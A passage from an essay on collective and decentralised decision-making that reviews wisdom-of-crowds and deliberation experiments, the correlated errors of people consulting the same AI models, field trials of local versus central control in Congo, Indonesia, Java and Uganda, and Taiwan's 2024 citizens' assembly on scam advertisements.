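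Romaniega answered them by re-examining the theorem's assumptions, which include that solvers never make a solution worse and that they all agree on which solutions are better. When he removes the copies of solvers and uses assumptions he considers more realistic, he gets the opposite theorem, in which ability beats diversity. He concludes that a group needs someone who can improve a solution where the others fail, which is a kind of ability.

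The repaired theorem is still useful for choosing a panel. A hospital assessing an AI tool would gain little from a fifth oncologist who overlooks the same problems as the other four, and might gain more from a nurse or a software engineer. But the theorem is weak support for democracy in general, because it assumes that people agree about which outcomes are better, and voters often don't. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has nevertheless made it central to her argument for "open democracy".

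### What happens when people influence one another

The formulas treat people's guesses as fixed, but people who learn what others think often change their minds. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this on 144 students in Zurich. In sessions of 12, the students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions five times each, estimating quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Between rounds they saw either no information about the others' answers, the average of all 12 answers, or every answer. They earned money only for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to conform.

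When students saw other people's answers, their own answers became more similar, but the group's error barely changed. The correct answer tended to end up near the edge of their range, yet the students grew more confident.

The loss of diversity isn't entirely harmful. If diversity falls while the group's error stays the same, the diversity identity implies that the average member has become more accurate, and Farrell's 2011 reanalysis of the data found this improvement. The danger is greater for an outsider, such as a minister, who sees several advisers agree and assumes they must be right.

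How the answers were combined also made a large difference. The true number of murders was 198, but a few students guessed far too high, which raised the ordinary average to 838. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so reduces the effect of very large ones, was 174. Across the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21% of cases, compared with 77% for the geometric mean.

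In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether a group's accuracy depends on who sees whose answers. They randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In a decentralised network, everyone saw the answers of the same number of others. In a centralised network, one person had far more influence than the rest. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's. The decentralised groups' average answers became more accurate. In the centralised groups, the result depended on the person at the centre, and the average was as likely to get worse as to get better.

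The decentralised groups improved because people with better answers changed them less. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 150 and 180, averaging 140. If each moves halfway towards the average of the other two, the group's average stays at 140. But if the first person doesn't move, it falls to 127.5. The improvement depends on accurate people being more stubborn, and they aren't always. In a later experiment by Becker on financial forecasts, groups converged on their original average.

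A central person can also improve an estimate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that centralised influence did better on questions that produced a few enormous guesses, while decentralised influence did better when guesses were more evenly spread. They treat any group as more centralised once its members have communicated, because some people are more talkative, persuasive or stubborn than others. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) similarly argues that open discussion acts like a centralised network.

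For example, suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 100 and a tenth guesses 1,100. Their average is 200. If one person chosen at random gets a third of the influence and the average gets the rest, the estimate improves to 167 nine times out of ten, when that person guessed 100, but worsens to 500 when that person guessed 1,100.

The centralised estimate is usually closer, but the average miss is 100 with or without centralisation. The theory of Almaatouq and colleagues measures how often centralisation gives the closer estimate, but not how large its misses are when it doesn't. If a bad enough estimate could lead to irreversible harm, a rare large miss may matter more than being closer most of the time. The group could also take the middle guess, which is 100, without giving anyone special influence.

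A hub has a different advantage when people need to combine scattered facts, not just average their guesses. According to *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems*, a hub almost guarantees that someone at the centre will have access to all the critical information. That person can also become a bottleneck.

### Several small debates

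In most of these experiments, people saw numbers but couldn't discuss them. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which they could. At a live event, 5,180 people had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five and had a minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, they answered all eight again alone.

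Averaging the answers of four groups that had discussed the questions produced 49% less error than averaging the first guesses of 1,400 individuals. A second chance to answer doesn't explain this, because averaging people's second answers to questions they hadn't discussed reduced the error by less than 3%. In a laboratory follow-up with 100 people, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together, rating this explanation 7.7 out of 10 on average.

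The answers from one or two groups were no better than the average of the same people's first guesses. Answers became more alike within each group but moved further apart between groups, so the groups' remaining errors could cancel out. This suggests a regulator with 20 advisers should consider four separate panels of five before putting them all in one room. The regulator would still need somebody to combine the four answers.

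### Are some groups good at everything?

Individuals who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups have a similar general ability. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single statistical factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in performance. The members' own intelligence predicted this factor only weakly. Groups scored higher when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when they took more equal turns speaking.

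Other psychologists disputed this. In three studies, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found that members' IQs explained most of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. In 2021 a team that included Woolley combined 22 samples, with more than 5,000 people in total, and again found a general factor. The way a group worked together predicted that factor better than its members' individual skill did.

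The later study has far more data, but the dispute over individual ability still matters to anyone choosing a committee. If Bates and Gupta are right, a group's performance depends mostly on how able its members are. The link with turn-taking also does not prove that a chair who enforced equal turns would improve a group's decisions, because Woolley's team observed how groups talked without instructing them.

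### Does deliberation improve reasoning about contested choices?

The jury theorem and the estimation experiments require a question whose correct answer exists before the group meets. The question of whether a model can write a cyberattack has such an answer. The decision to release the model also depends on how to weigh its users' benefits against its victims' losses, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct way to weigh them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that political questions are often ambiguous. If 60 voters judge what is best for the country and 41 judge what is best for themselves, there is no single standard for whether the majority is right.

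Laboratory experiments also leave out much of what makes real decisions difficult. Lorenz and colleagues avoided questions that people had no idea how to answer, but perhaps nobody knows much about a technology that is only months old. People guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower have no stake in the answer, whereas companies, competitors and customers all gain or lose from a decision about a new model, and some have reasons to mislead the others. The experiments are therefore good evidence on how to pool factual estimates, but they can't show whose losses should count for more.

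Researchers who study contested choices can't check whether the decision was right, so they often measure how people reason. In *How Deliberation Happens* (2024), Simon Niemeyer and colleagues examined 19 deliberative forums, including citizens' assemblies. Participants rated a list of considerations and ranked the policy options before and after deliberating. The researchers then compared how much each pair of participants agreed about the considerations with how much they agreed about the policies.

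Suppose Ana and Ben both think that an AI assistant would save care workers time and that its errors are easy to correct, but Ana wants to adopt it and Ben wants to ban it. At least one of them hasn't connected these reasons to the policy, or is relying on a reason that isn't on the list. Such mismatches lower the group's score. If Ben instead thought the errors were dangerous, the two would agree less but the score would be higher, so the measure distinguishes better reasoning from consensus.

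Scores rose in the great majority of the forums, and rose most where organisers had spent time building the group, for example by helping members agree on how to treat one another. This preparation was especially important for complicated issues. Without it, telling members that their recommendations would directly affect policy seemed to make their reasoning about such issues worse, which is a warning for anyone who wants to give an assembly real power over AI. A group can also be consistent but wrong if its members draw sensible conclusions from a false account of what a model can do.

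The political scientist James Fishkin has tested deliberation since the 1990s with *deliberative polls*. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss the issues in moderated groups and question experts, and survey them again. Nobody has to reach agreement. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, and gave the same surveys to a control group who stayed at home. Those who attended moved closer together on many of the policies that had most divided Republicans and Democrats, and they felt less hostile towards the other party.

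The control group makes it unlikely that outside news caused the changes. But participants read, listened, talked and met strangers during the weekend, and the control group doesn't show which of these changed their minds. In a 2022 study, Fishkin and others looked for signs that group pressure was responsible for opinion changes in 21 deliberative polls. They found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become uniform, go to extremes or follow their more privileged members. The participants may therefore have changed their minds for good reasons, but the change alone doesn't show that their judgment improved.

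Deliberation does better in these studies than in the Zurich experiment, perhaps because participants shared reasons rather than numbers. When people exchange their sources and arguments, their judgements become more alike, but each person also has more information to base a judgement on. A group whose members start with the same information gains little from this.

### When everyone consults the same AI

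A language model can give people a shared source even if they never meet. Suppose each of Condorcet's 101 voters can ask the same AI model, which is right 70% of the time. Each voter copies its answer half the time and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is right 55% of the time. Each voter is now right 62.5% of the time, up from 55%, and so has a good reason to ask the model. But the majority is right only 70% of the time, down from 84%, because it almost always follows the model.

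Consulting several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall together. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors reduces the variance of the error by two-thirds if the errors are independent, but by only 15% if they correlate at 0.77.

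Part of that correlation is unavoidable. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who both gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither was biased. But the three models did share a bias, since they all overestimated how often the answer would be yes. The models are now old, so the exact figure may not hold for newer ones.

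Other studies find more variety. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the correlation between models' scores ranged from −0.45 on a molecule-design task to 0.50 on finding a short route between 100 points. These correlations are based on scores from repeated runs, not errors across many questions, so they aren't directly comparable with Spiro's figure, but they suggest that overlap depends on the task. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a formula to combine forecasts from 15 models. The formula tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and a model's own accuracy barely affected its weight.

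Debate among copies of one model doesn't create the missing variety. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) applied the design of the Eiffel Tower experiment to AI models and found that, in groups of three copies of the same model, deliberation gave no better answers than averaging the copies' separate estimates.

It is less clear whether people are absorbing the models' errors. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than he would expect if people were simply learning the truth. His test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. The later forecasts also dated from as early as February 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for only about two months. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than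 the models, so they had less reason than most people to copy them.

The result therefore offers little reassurance about a council or hospital whose staff now ask a chatbot every day. A government that gives 50 local panels the same AI briefing has spread out authority but may get far fewer than 50 independent opinions. It could ask members to record their own views first, as the organisers of the Eiffel Tower experiment did, and give different panels different sources.

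## Do local decision-makers do better than a central authority?

Fifty panels with fifty different briefings could still decide badly, because people outside a laboratory have relatives to favour, superiors to please and work to get back to. Economists have tested how much this matters by giving local people more control over real decisions in some places than in others. They usually choose the places at random, so any later difference probably comes from the change in control and not from the places. These trials cover taxes, aid payments, roads, clinics and forests, mostly in poorer countries, and none concerns AI. In most of them, local people knew something useful that the central authority didn't. Whether they used that knowledge well depended on what they stood to gain and on who could check them.

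### What is local knowledge worth?

In 2018, a property tax campaign in Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, directly tested Hayek's "man on the spot". The provincial government wanted more revenue, and it chose by lot whether state agents or city chiefs would collect the tax door to door in each neighbourhood. Neighbourhood elders nominate the chiefs, who settle disputes and organise road and bridge repairs. *Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, 2021) covers 45,162 properties in 356 neighbourhoods. Both kinds of collector charged the same tax, about $2 a year for a mud-brick house and $9 for a cement one, and earned a commission on what they deposited.

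State agents persuaded 6.3% of property owners to pay the tax, and chiefs persuaded 9.5%. Using chiefs raised revenue by 44%, but from such a low base that the gain was about five US cents per property. A warning about fines in the tax letter raised compliance by about a fifth as much as using chiefs did.

The chiefs did better than the state agents only when they could choose which houses to go back to. They were more likely to return to owners who had cash and thought well of the government, which a stranger couldn't tell by looking at the house. When collectors first registered the properties, they had to call at every house in order and ask everyone for payment, and the chiefs did no better. The chiefs also made no more visits than the state agents, and they don't seem to have been more persuasive.

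In a third group of neighbourhoods, state agents first spent half a day with the chief, going through the register line by line while the chief rated each owner's ability and willingness to pay on a three-point scale. When Balán and colleagues compared all three arrangements at once, this consultation raised compliance by 2.2 percentage points over state agents alone, and chief collection raised it by 4.6. (The 4.6 is higher than the 3.2 points in the main comparison partly because the two estimates adjust differently for the timing of the campaign.) So half a day of consultation, recorded in writing, gave state agents about half of the chiefs' advantage. This supports Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's claim that much local knowledge can be passed to a central authority. The other half may come partly from knowledge that doesn't fit on a three-point scale, such as the time of day when people have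 money.

The chiefs also classified houses more accurately than the state agents did, and they more often exempted elderly and disabled owners, as the law requires. But they took more bribes on most measures, which put the share of households that paid one 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points higher under the chiefs, though one survey found no difference. The most common bribe was 1,000 Congolese francs, which owners nearly always paid instead of the tax. That was slightly more than the 750 or 900 francs in commission that a collector earned by depositing the full 3,000 francs due on a cheap house.

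Balán and colleagues calculate that a government would prefer state agents only if it thought a dollar of bribes did 15 times as much harm as a dollar of revenue did good. Few finance ministries would weigh bribes that heavily, but the people paying them might weigh them differently. The tax burden also shifted towards owners of cheaper houses, who made up all the extra payers, while compliance among owners of expensive houses stayed the same. Payers in the chiefs' neighbourhoods didn't have lower incomes than those elsewhere, although that comparison rests on only 228 households. The trial is therefore good evidence that chiefs judged accurately who would pay. It is weaker evidence on whether the resulting tax fitted what residents valued, though their trust in the government did not fall.

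The study also doesn't show that chiefs would do better everywhere. A tax office with good records from employers and banks would need chiefs less. In the American Economic Association's *Building state capacity with local elites* (2022), Jonathan Weigel, one of the researchers, calls the arrangement "a useful first step" for states without such records.

A central authority can also do badly because it is slow. In Punjab, Pakistan, officials who buy goods for the government need monitors to approve their purchases. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial, run with the provincial government, that shifted authority from monitors to buyers. The trial covered 600 officials in 26 districts. Autonomy cut the prices buyers paid by 9% without reducing quality.

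The saving was larger where the monitor tended to leave approvals until the end of the financial year. The trial also tested performance pay, which had little effect except where the monitor approved purchases promptly. Bandiera and colleagues conclude that the right remedy depends on which level of the hierarchy is causing the problem. A bonus doesn't help a buyer who is stuck waiting for approval, and autonomy adds little if the monitor is already quick. The result concerns accuracy only in the narrow sense of value for money. Still, the central check in this trial cost more than it saved, which is a reason for caution about the usual argument for such checks.

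Delay does the most harm when conditions change quickly, as they did for businesses in the recession of 2008–09. In a recession, a plant manager's knowledge is more useful because last month's figures are soon out of date, but the manager may avoid necessary but painful decisions, such as closures. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) analysed two large datasets, one on firms in ten OECD countries and one on workplaces in the United States. They found that in the sectors the recession hit hardest, such as durable goods, which customers can put off buying, firms whose headquarters had delegated more power beforehand did better than centralised firms. In an earlier version of the paper, Aghion and colleagues attributed about 15% of the differences in countries' growth after the crisis to the way their firms were organised.

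The study did not randomly assign these firms to a structure, so the decentralised ones may have had other advantages, such as better managers. Aghion and colleagues ruled out some rival explanations, including managers' fear of bankruptcy, and they say that decentralisation will be "suboptimal in many environments". The study also measured success by the firm's own performance, so a plant that grew by dumping waste in a river would have counted as a success.

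### A formula against a village meeting

We can eventually find out whether somebody will pay a tax, but whether somebody is poor depends partly on what people mean by "poor". An experiment in Indonesia is the closest anyone has come to testing a central formula against the judgement of people who know one another.

Many poor people work informally and have no payslips, so a government can't look up their incomes. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of deciding who should receive aid in 640 villages. In the first, called a *proxy means test*, a formula predicted each household's spending from the things it owned. In the second, villagers met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. The third combined the two.

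The official measure of poverty was consumption of less than $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices. On that measure, the meetings and the mixed method both did somewhat worse than the formula at finding the poor. The difference was too small to have much effect on poverty under a typical aid programme.

The meetings' errors seemed to arise because villagers had a different idea of poverty. Their lists matched how individual villagers ranked one another, and how households rated themselves, more closely than they matched spending. Alatas and colleagues also looked for *elite capture*, in which local leaders use their position to steer benefits to themselves, their relatives or their supporters, and concluded that it did not explain the errors.

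For example, a village might have one payment left and two candidates. A labourer's family spends $1.80 per person per day. A widow spends $2.20, but she has borrowed most of it and has no children to help her. The villagers meet and give the payment to the widow. This is a mistake by the official measure, because only the labourer is below $2, yet everyone at the meeting, including the labourer, may believe that the widow is poorer.

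People in villages that held meetings were also more satisfied with the list of recipients and with the process. The formula was more accurate by the government's own definition, but the meetings suited villagers better. A government that looked only at its consumption figures would have judged the meetings slightly worse and missed why people preferred them.

Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of fit, because people may like a procedure simply for having taken part in it, whatever it decides. A meeting can also please most of a village while passing over a household that nobody likes. The match with households' ratings of themselves is better evidence, since it includes the views of people who might have said little at the meeting. The trial also gives reason to doubt that combining a formula with a meeting gets the best of both. The researchers reported no notable sign that the mixed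 method came closer to the formula than to the meetings on the official measure.

Machine learning has since given governments a way to identify poor households without asking anyone. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared a proxy means test, community nominations and an algorithm that predicted poverty from mobile phone records. The comparison used a programme in Bangladesh that was choosing the 22,000 poorest of 106,000 households for payments of $300 each. The proxy means test was again the most accurate, but the phone algorithm became better value in national programmes, which have to screen very large numbers of households.

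The size of the budget matters too, according to another version of *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*. If visiting a household costs $4, visiting 100,000 households costs $400,000, which is 7% of a $6 million programme but two-thirds of a $600,000 one. A small programme may therefore help more people by using a cheaper, less accurate algorithm. The study supports the argument that AI reduces the centre's disadvantage in knowledge, at least for facts like spending that leave traces in data. It does not show whether people would accept a list drawn up from their phone records as readily as the Indonesian villagers accepted one drawn up by their neighbours.

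### Who watches the local leaders?

Local leaders may know the facts and still have reasons to act against the people they serve. In Java, some of the money recorded as spent on village roads did not go into building them. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) measured the loss in more than 600 villages by comparing the official accounts with independent engineers' estimates of what each road had cost. It also compared a central remedy with a local one.

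The centralised remedy was a government audit. The government normally audited about 4% of projects, but in the villages chosen for this part of the trial it audited all of them. The share of money that went missing fell by eight percentage points, or about $800 on a road budgeted at $10,000. The savings more than covered the cost of the audits.

The local remedy was to involve more villagers in checking the project, by inviting them to meetings and giving them comment forms. Olken found that on average this did little. It reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of the spending. A labourer knows whether he has been paid and gains by complaining if he hasn't. But a villager who suspects that the road contains too little gravel has to spend an evening arguing with the village head for a benefit that everybody shares, so each person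 has a reason to leave it to somebody else, which economists call the *free-rider problem*.

Capture by village officials also played a part. J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, reports that the comment forms reduced corruption only when schools handed them out, and not when the officials under scrutiny controlled who received them.

A later paper, also called *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), built on Olken's experiment by separating the villages that faced an audit from those that didn't. Involving villagers had a large effect on missing money, but only where there was no audit. Villagers may have seen less point in checking the accounts when a government auditor was coming anyway. If so, the low average understates what local monitoring can do alone, and a government that can't afford to audit everything has more reason to try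 it. The audits still worked, so the finding supports choosing where to send auditors rather than abandoning audits.

Patients in Uganda seemed at first to be much better monitors than Olken's villagers. In 2009 the economists Björkman and Svensson published *Power to the People*, which reported a trial covering 50 rural health centres. The trial tested a campaign that told communities how their local clinic was performing and encouraged them to press for improvement. According to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*, the results included a 33% fall in deaths among children under five.

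*Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) did not reproduce the earlier trial's results. It tested the same model on a much larger scale, with 376 health centres in 16 districts and more than 14,000 households, according to a 2019 version of the paper. Treatment and patient satisfaction improved modestly, but people did not use the clinics more and their health was no better.

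There are several possible reasons for the difference. *Bottom-up Accountability in Uganda*, a reply to the larger trial, notes that only 25 health centres ran the original campaign and questions how the larger trial measured community monitoring. With so few clinics, only a very large effect can be distinguished from chance, so a trial that finds an effect is likely to exaggerate it. *Information Improves Provider Behaviour* (Donato and Garcia Mosqueira, 2018), a reanalysis of the original data, confirmed that staff behaved differently and that people used the clinics more, but qualified some of the other findings. Raffler and colleagues add that such a campaign's success depends on how healthy people are when it begins, which may have changed between the two trials.

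The larger trial also found no increase in pressure from citizens, which was supposed to produce the other effects. So it shows that outsiders had trouble getting patients to put pressure on clinics, but not what would happen if patients did so or had the authority to replace a manager. Giving people information without authority offers little protection against uncorrected mistakes, and the ability to correct mistakes is the fourth test of a wise decision.

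In community-driven development, a government or donor provides money and the community controls what to build and how to spend it. The World Bank alone was supporting more than 190 active projects in 78 countries, according to *Community-Driven Development* (Wong and Guggenheim, 2018).

*Radical Decentralization* (Casey, 2018) reviewed the randomised trials of such projects. Communities built useful things at low cost, often in difficult places, and earned modest economic returns. But there was little evidence that the projects changed how villages later made decisions or gave poor people lasting influence. Casey suggests that part of the theory behind the projects was mistaken, because villages did not appear to lack the trust and cooperation that the projects set out to build. Many villages did have institutions that excluded people, and the projects didn't fix those.

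Casey's review gives some support to the idea that local control delivers schools and wells, but little to the hope that practice in running projects will break a village elite's hold on power. It also points out that participation takes up poor people's time, which advocates tend to leave out. If 100 people each attend five three-hour meetings about a well, they give up 1,500 hours, or nearly 190 eight-hour working days.

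### When the monitors depend on the resource

Local monitoring has a better record with shared water and forests. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether outsiders could introduce one of Ostrom's principles, monitoring by users. The researchers ran coordinated trials in six countries, which the University of Michigan lists as Brazil, Costa Rica, Peru, Uganda, Liberia and China. Governments or charities helped 400 randomly chosen communities set up their own monitoring, and 347 others served for comparison.

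EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts* reports that communities with monitoring used significantly less of the shared resource, were more satisfied with it, and knew more about how to manage it. Lower use matters for avoiding irreversible harm, since a forest or an aquifer may not recover once exhausted. Satisfaction is some evidence that the management suits local needs.

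Running similar trials in six places makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one of them, which was the problem seen with the Ugandan clinics. But monitoring a forest in Peru and monitoring groundwater in Brazil are different activities. *Synthesizing evidence in sustainability science through harmonized experiments* (Ferraro and Agrawal, 2021) discusses what researchers can learn from combining results from such trials. The trials also compared local monitoring with whatever was there before, not with well-funded central inspection like the Javanese audits, so finding out which of the two protects a forest better would require another experiment.

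### Why does local control work in some places and fail in others?

The differences between these results are easier to understand when we consider what residents knew and what they gained by using that knowledge. The two middle columns below are interpretations of how each programme worked, not measurements.

| Task | What local people knew | What they gained by doing it well | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
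| Collecting tax in Kananga | Who had cash and would pay | A commission | More revenue, more bribes |
| Choosing aid recipients in Indonesia | Whom the neighbours thought poor | A list they could defend to one another | Slightly less accurate, better accepted |
| Checking wages on Javanese roads | Whether their own pay had arrived | Their pay | Less money missing |
| Checking materials on the same roads | Little about quantities or prices | A small share of a better road | No effect |
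| Pressing for better clinics in Uganda | How the staff treated them | A small share of better care | No more pressure than before |
| Watching shared water and forests | Who was using how much | A supply that lasts | Less use |

The Punjab trial fits this pattern less well. Officials there cut prices after gaining autonomy without a bonus, which suggests that some people do a job properly once they are free to, and that money is only one of the incentives that matter.

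Open procedures may do more to prevent capture than the choice between a local and a central body. Capture did not explain the errors of the Indonesian meetings, where the whole village discussed people everyone knew. It was a problem in Java when officials could decide who got a comment form, and in Kananga, where chiefs could take a bribe in a private conversation on a doorstep. However, no trial varied openness in all these settings, and a pattern drawn from a handful of studies in different countries might not hold in another.

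The local decision-makers who did well usually had help from a central authority. Kananga's chiefs used tax rates, training and receipt printers from the provincial government, and they could cite its fines. The communities in the six-country trials didn't start monitoring on their own. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009) make the same point in the title of their fisheries study, *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*. A fishing village can hold its own members to a catch limit, but it may need a higher authority to keep out boats from the next port.

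These trials mostly compare two ways of dividing work between a central authority and local decision-makers, so they are poor evidence about either system in its pure form, and none of them tested full polycentric governance. Kananga's chiefs chose which households to visit but had no say in the tax rate. The Indonesian villagers chose who received aid after somebody else had decided to provide it.

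### How far do the results reach?

The trials are most relevant to how people use AI in a particular place. A care worker knows which clients an automated assistant will confuse, much as a chief knows which neighbours have cash. The Kananga result suggests that a health service would benefit from asking her, but might lose some of what she knows by recording it on a form. The Indonesian result suggests that clients may judge an assistant by standards that the supplier's figures don't cover. A decision to release a frontier model depends much less on such local knowledge.

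In that decision, the developers are closest to the facts. They know more about their models than any government does, but they also gain from a lenient judgement, as the chiefs and the Javanese village officials did. Olken's trial supports using checks that are certain to happen and that the people under scrutiny don't control, but under the September 2026 accord each company hires its own auditor. This is only an analogy, because methods for measuring how dangerous a model is are less settled than those engineers use to estimate how much gravel is in a road.

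The trials also report averages, which can mislead when a single bad decision does most of the damage. Suppose 100 districts each decide for themselves, and 99 decide well. A bad decision about roads affects one district, but a decision to publish the parameters of a dangerous model affects people in all 100 and cannot be undone. None of these studies involved harm of that kind, and apart from the work on forests and water, they provide almost no evidence about irreversible harm.

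The speed of AI development is a further difficulty. Aghion's firms are evidence that local managers can respond well when conditions change fast, but a firm that guesses wrong mostly hurts itself. Research on public decisions also moves much more slowly than AI. The study of Kananga's 2018 tax campaign appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2022, and ten years passed between the first Ugandan trial and the report that a larger one had not reproduced its main result.

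Governments could still run quicker trials on the use of AI. A health service could choose some hospitals at random and let them approve AI tools themselves, while the rest waited for a national body to approve them. After six months, it could compare the two groups' errors, delays, costs and patient complaints. It would have to limit the trial to tools that a hospital can switch off.

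## Have public deliberation and local consent changed how a technology was used?

The trials in Kananga and Java gave local people a defined job, such as collecting a tax or checking the wages on a road project. In most public deliberation about technology, people can only advise, and a government or company decides what to do with the advice. Sometimes the advice has an effect. Taiwan passed a law that resembles what one assembly reportedly proposed, and AI companies have made a few small changes to their models' written rules after consulting the public. Local people have had the clearest influence where they could refuse, as towns in Finland and Sweden could when those countries were choosing where to bury nuclear waste.

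### Taiwan's assembly and the law on scam advertisements

The best-known case is the citizens' assembly in Taiwan in March 2024, which Audrey Tang's ministry organised while fake investment advertisements using celebrities' faces were spreading on Facebook. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, fewer than 1% of the 200,000 people who received a text message sent a valid reply. The 447 participants spent one afternoon online, discussing the issues in small groups and questioning eight experts.

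Tang, in *Communal AI for a Plural World*, describes three proposals from the groups:

- Platforms should label every advertisement as a probable scam until the advertiser signs it digitally.
- If somebody loses $7 million to an unsigned advertisement on Facebook, Facebook should owe them the $7 million.
- If a foreign platform ignores these rules, Taiwan should slow down its video service so that it loses business to competitors.

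Tang says that more than 85% of the members endorsed the package and that the rest could live with it. The ministry's published results, however, cover the broader topic of how platforms should use AI to protect the reliability of information. They give the level of support for separate proposals, none of which is one of Tang's three. The first column of figures in the table below comes from subtracting the changes that the ministry reports.

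| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should fine platforms heavily for harmful misuse of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break the standards | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% |

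Nearly nine in ten members wanted heavy fines before any discussion, so the assembly recorded existing support for regulation more than it created new support. Discussion mostly made members more cautious, especially about forcing companies to reveal their algorithms. It also didn't settle the first question on the agenda, who should bear the main responsibility, since at least 71% of members must have agreed both that platforms should and that the government should.

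The members were also less typical of Taiwan than Tang's account suggests. The organisers balanced the sample by age, sex and region. They wanted about half the members to need a computer or the internet at work, roughly the share among Taiwanese workers, but the final figure was 93%. Only 12% had no education beyond high school. Part of this imbalance was deliberate, since 12 of the 44 groups consisted of people who work in digital industries (Liu, 2024, *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*). But the assembly heard from few people with little schooling or experience of computers, who may be easier to deceive with a fake video.

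The assembly's advice was not binding, and the ministry described the members' opinions as a reference for the authorities. The Cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the assembly, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). Parliament passed the main law in July.

That law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, has a provision matching each of the three proposals. The law firm Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* sets out its terms. Large platforms must verify who is placing and paying for each advertisement, and must take down a suspected scam within 24 hours of learning about it. A platform that fails to do so may have to compensate victims alongside the fraudster, which is narrower than the automatic liability Tang describes. It can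 also be fined up to NT$10 million (about US$345,000), and in serious cases the government can restrict its traffic.

The resemblance is the best evidence that the assembly influenced the law, but Taiwan had begun acting against these advertisements months earlier. In October 2023 the Taipei Times (2023) reported new police rules for penalties under the securities law, aimed at fake advertisements that used famous names. A month before the assembly, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that in the second half of 2023 the police had asked social media companies to remove about 50,000 fraudulent advertisements, more than 90% of them on Facebook, and had complained that many soon reappeared. A law to make platforms do more was a likely next step, and there were foreign examples to follow. In April 2024 Lo (2024), a law professor, was urging Taiwan's parties to copy the European Union and Britain.

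Tang says the parties backed the law because any member who opposed it would have looked "pro-fraud". Opponents would have faced nearly the same problem without an assembly. The assembly may well have shaped details such as the traffic restrictions, or helped the bill pass faster, but there is little sign that Taiwan would have left the platforms unregulated without it.

### Why did the scam advertisements disappear?

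Official figures support Tang's claim that the fall was more than 94% in the twelve months after the law took effect. The Ministry of Digital Affairs said in June 2025 that fake celebrity advertisements had dropped from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000. Its *United Against Fraud* (2026) gives a 2024 peak of 38,139 impersonation advertisements a week and an average of about 670 in June 2026, a drop of 98%.

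Measuring from the worst week exaggerates the fall, but only slightly, since the count would still have dropped by 96% from a starting point of half the peak. A larger doubt is that the ministry counts only the advertisements its own scanning detects, so the count could fall while the fraud continues if fraudsters learn to avoid the scanner. The ministry says it keeps retraining the system for this reason. Tang claims in an essay for AI Frontiers that the scam advertisements were "gone" by 2025, but this is an overstatement, because the ministry was still telling platforms to remove more than 20,000 pieces of fraudulent content a month.

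Tang and the ministry disagree about why the number of advertisements fell. Tang told an audience in Oxford that it fell because "we gave people a voice", not because anyone had built a smarter filter. The ministry credited its AI filter, which scans for suspect advertisements so that platforms can remove them (Taipei Times, 2025).

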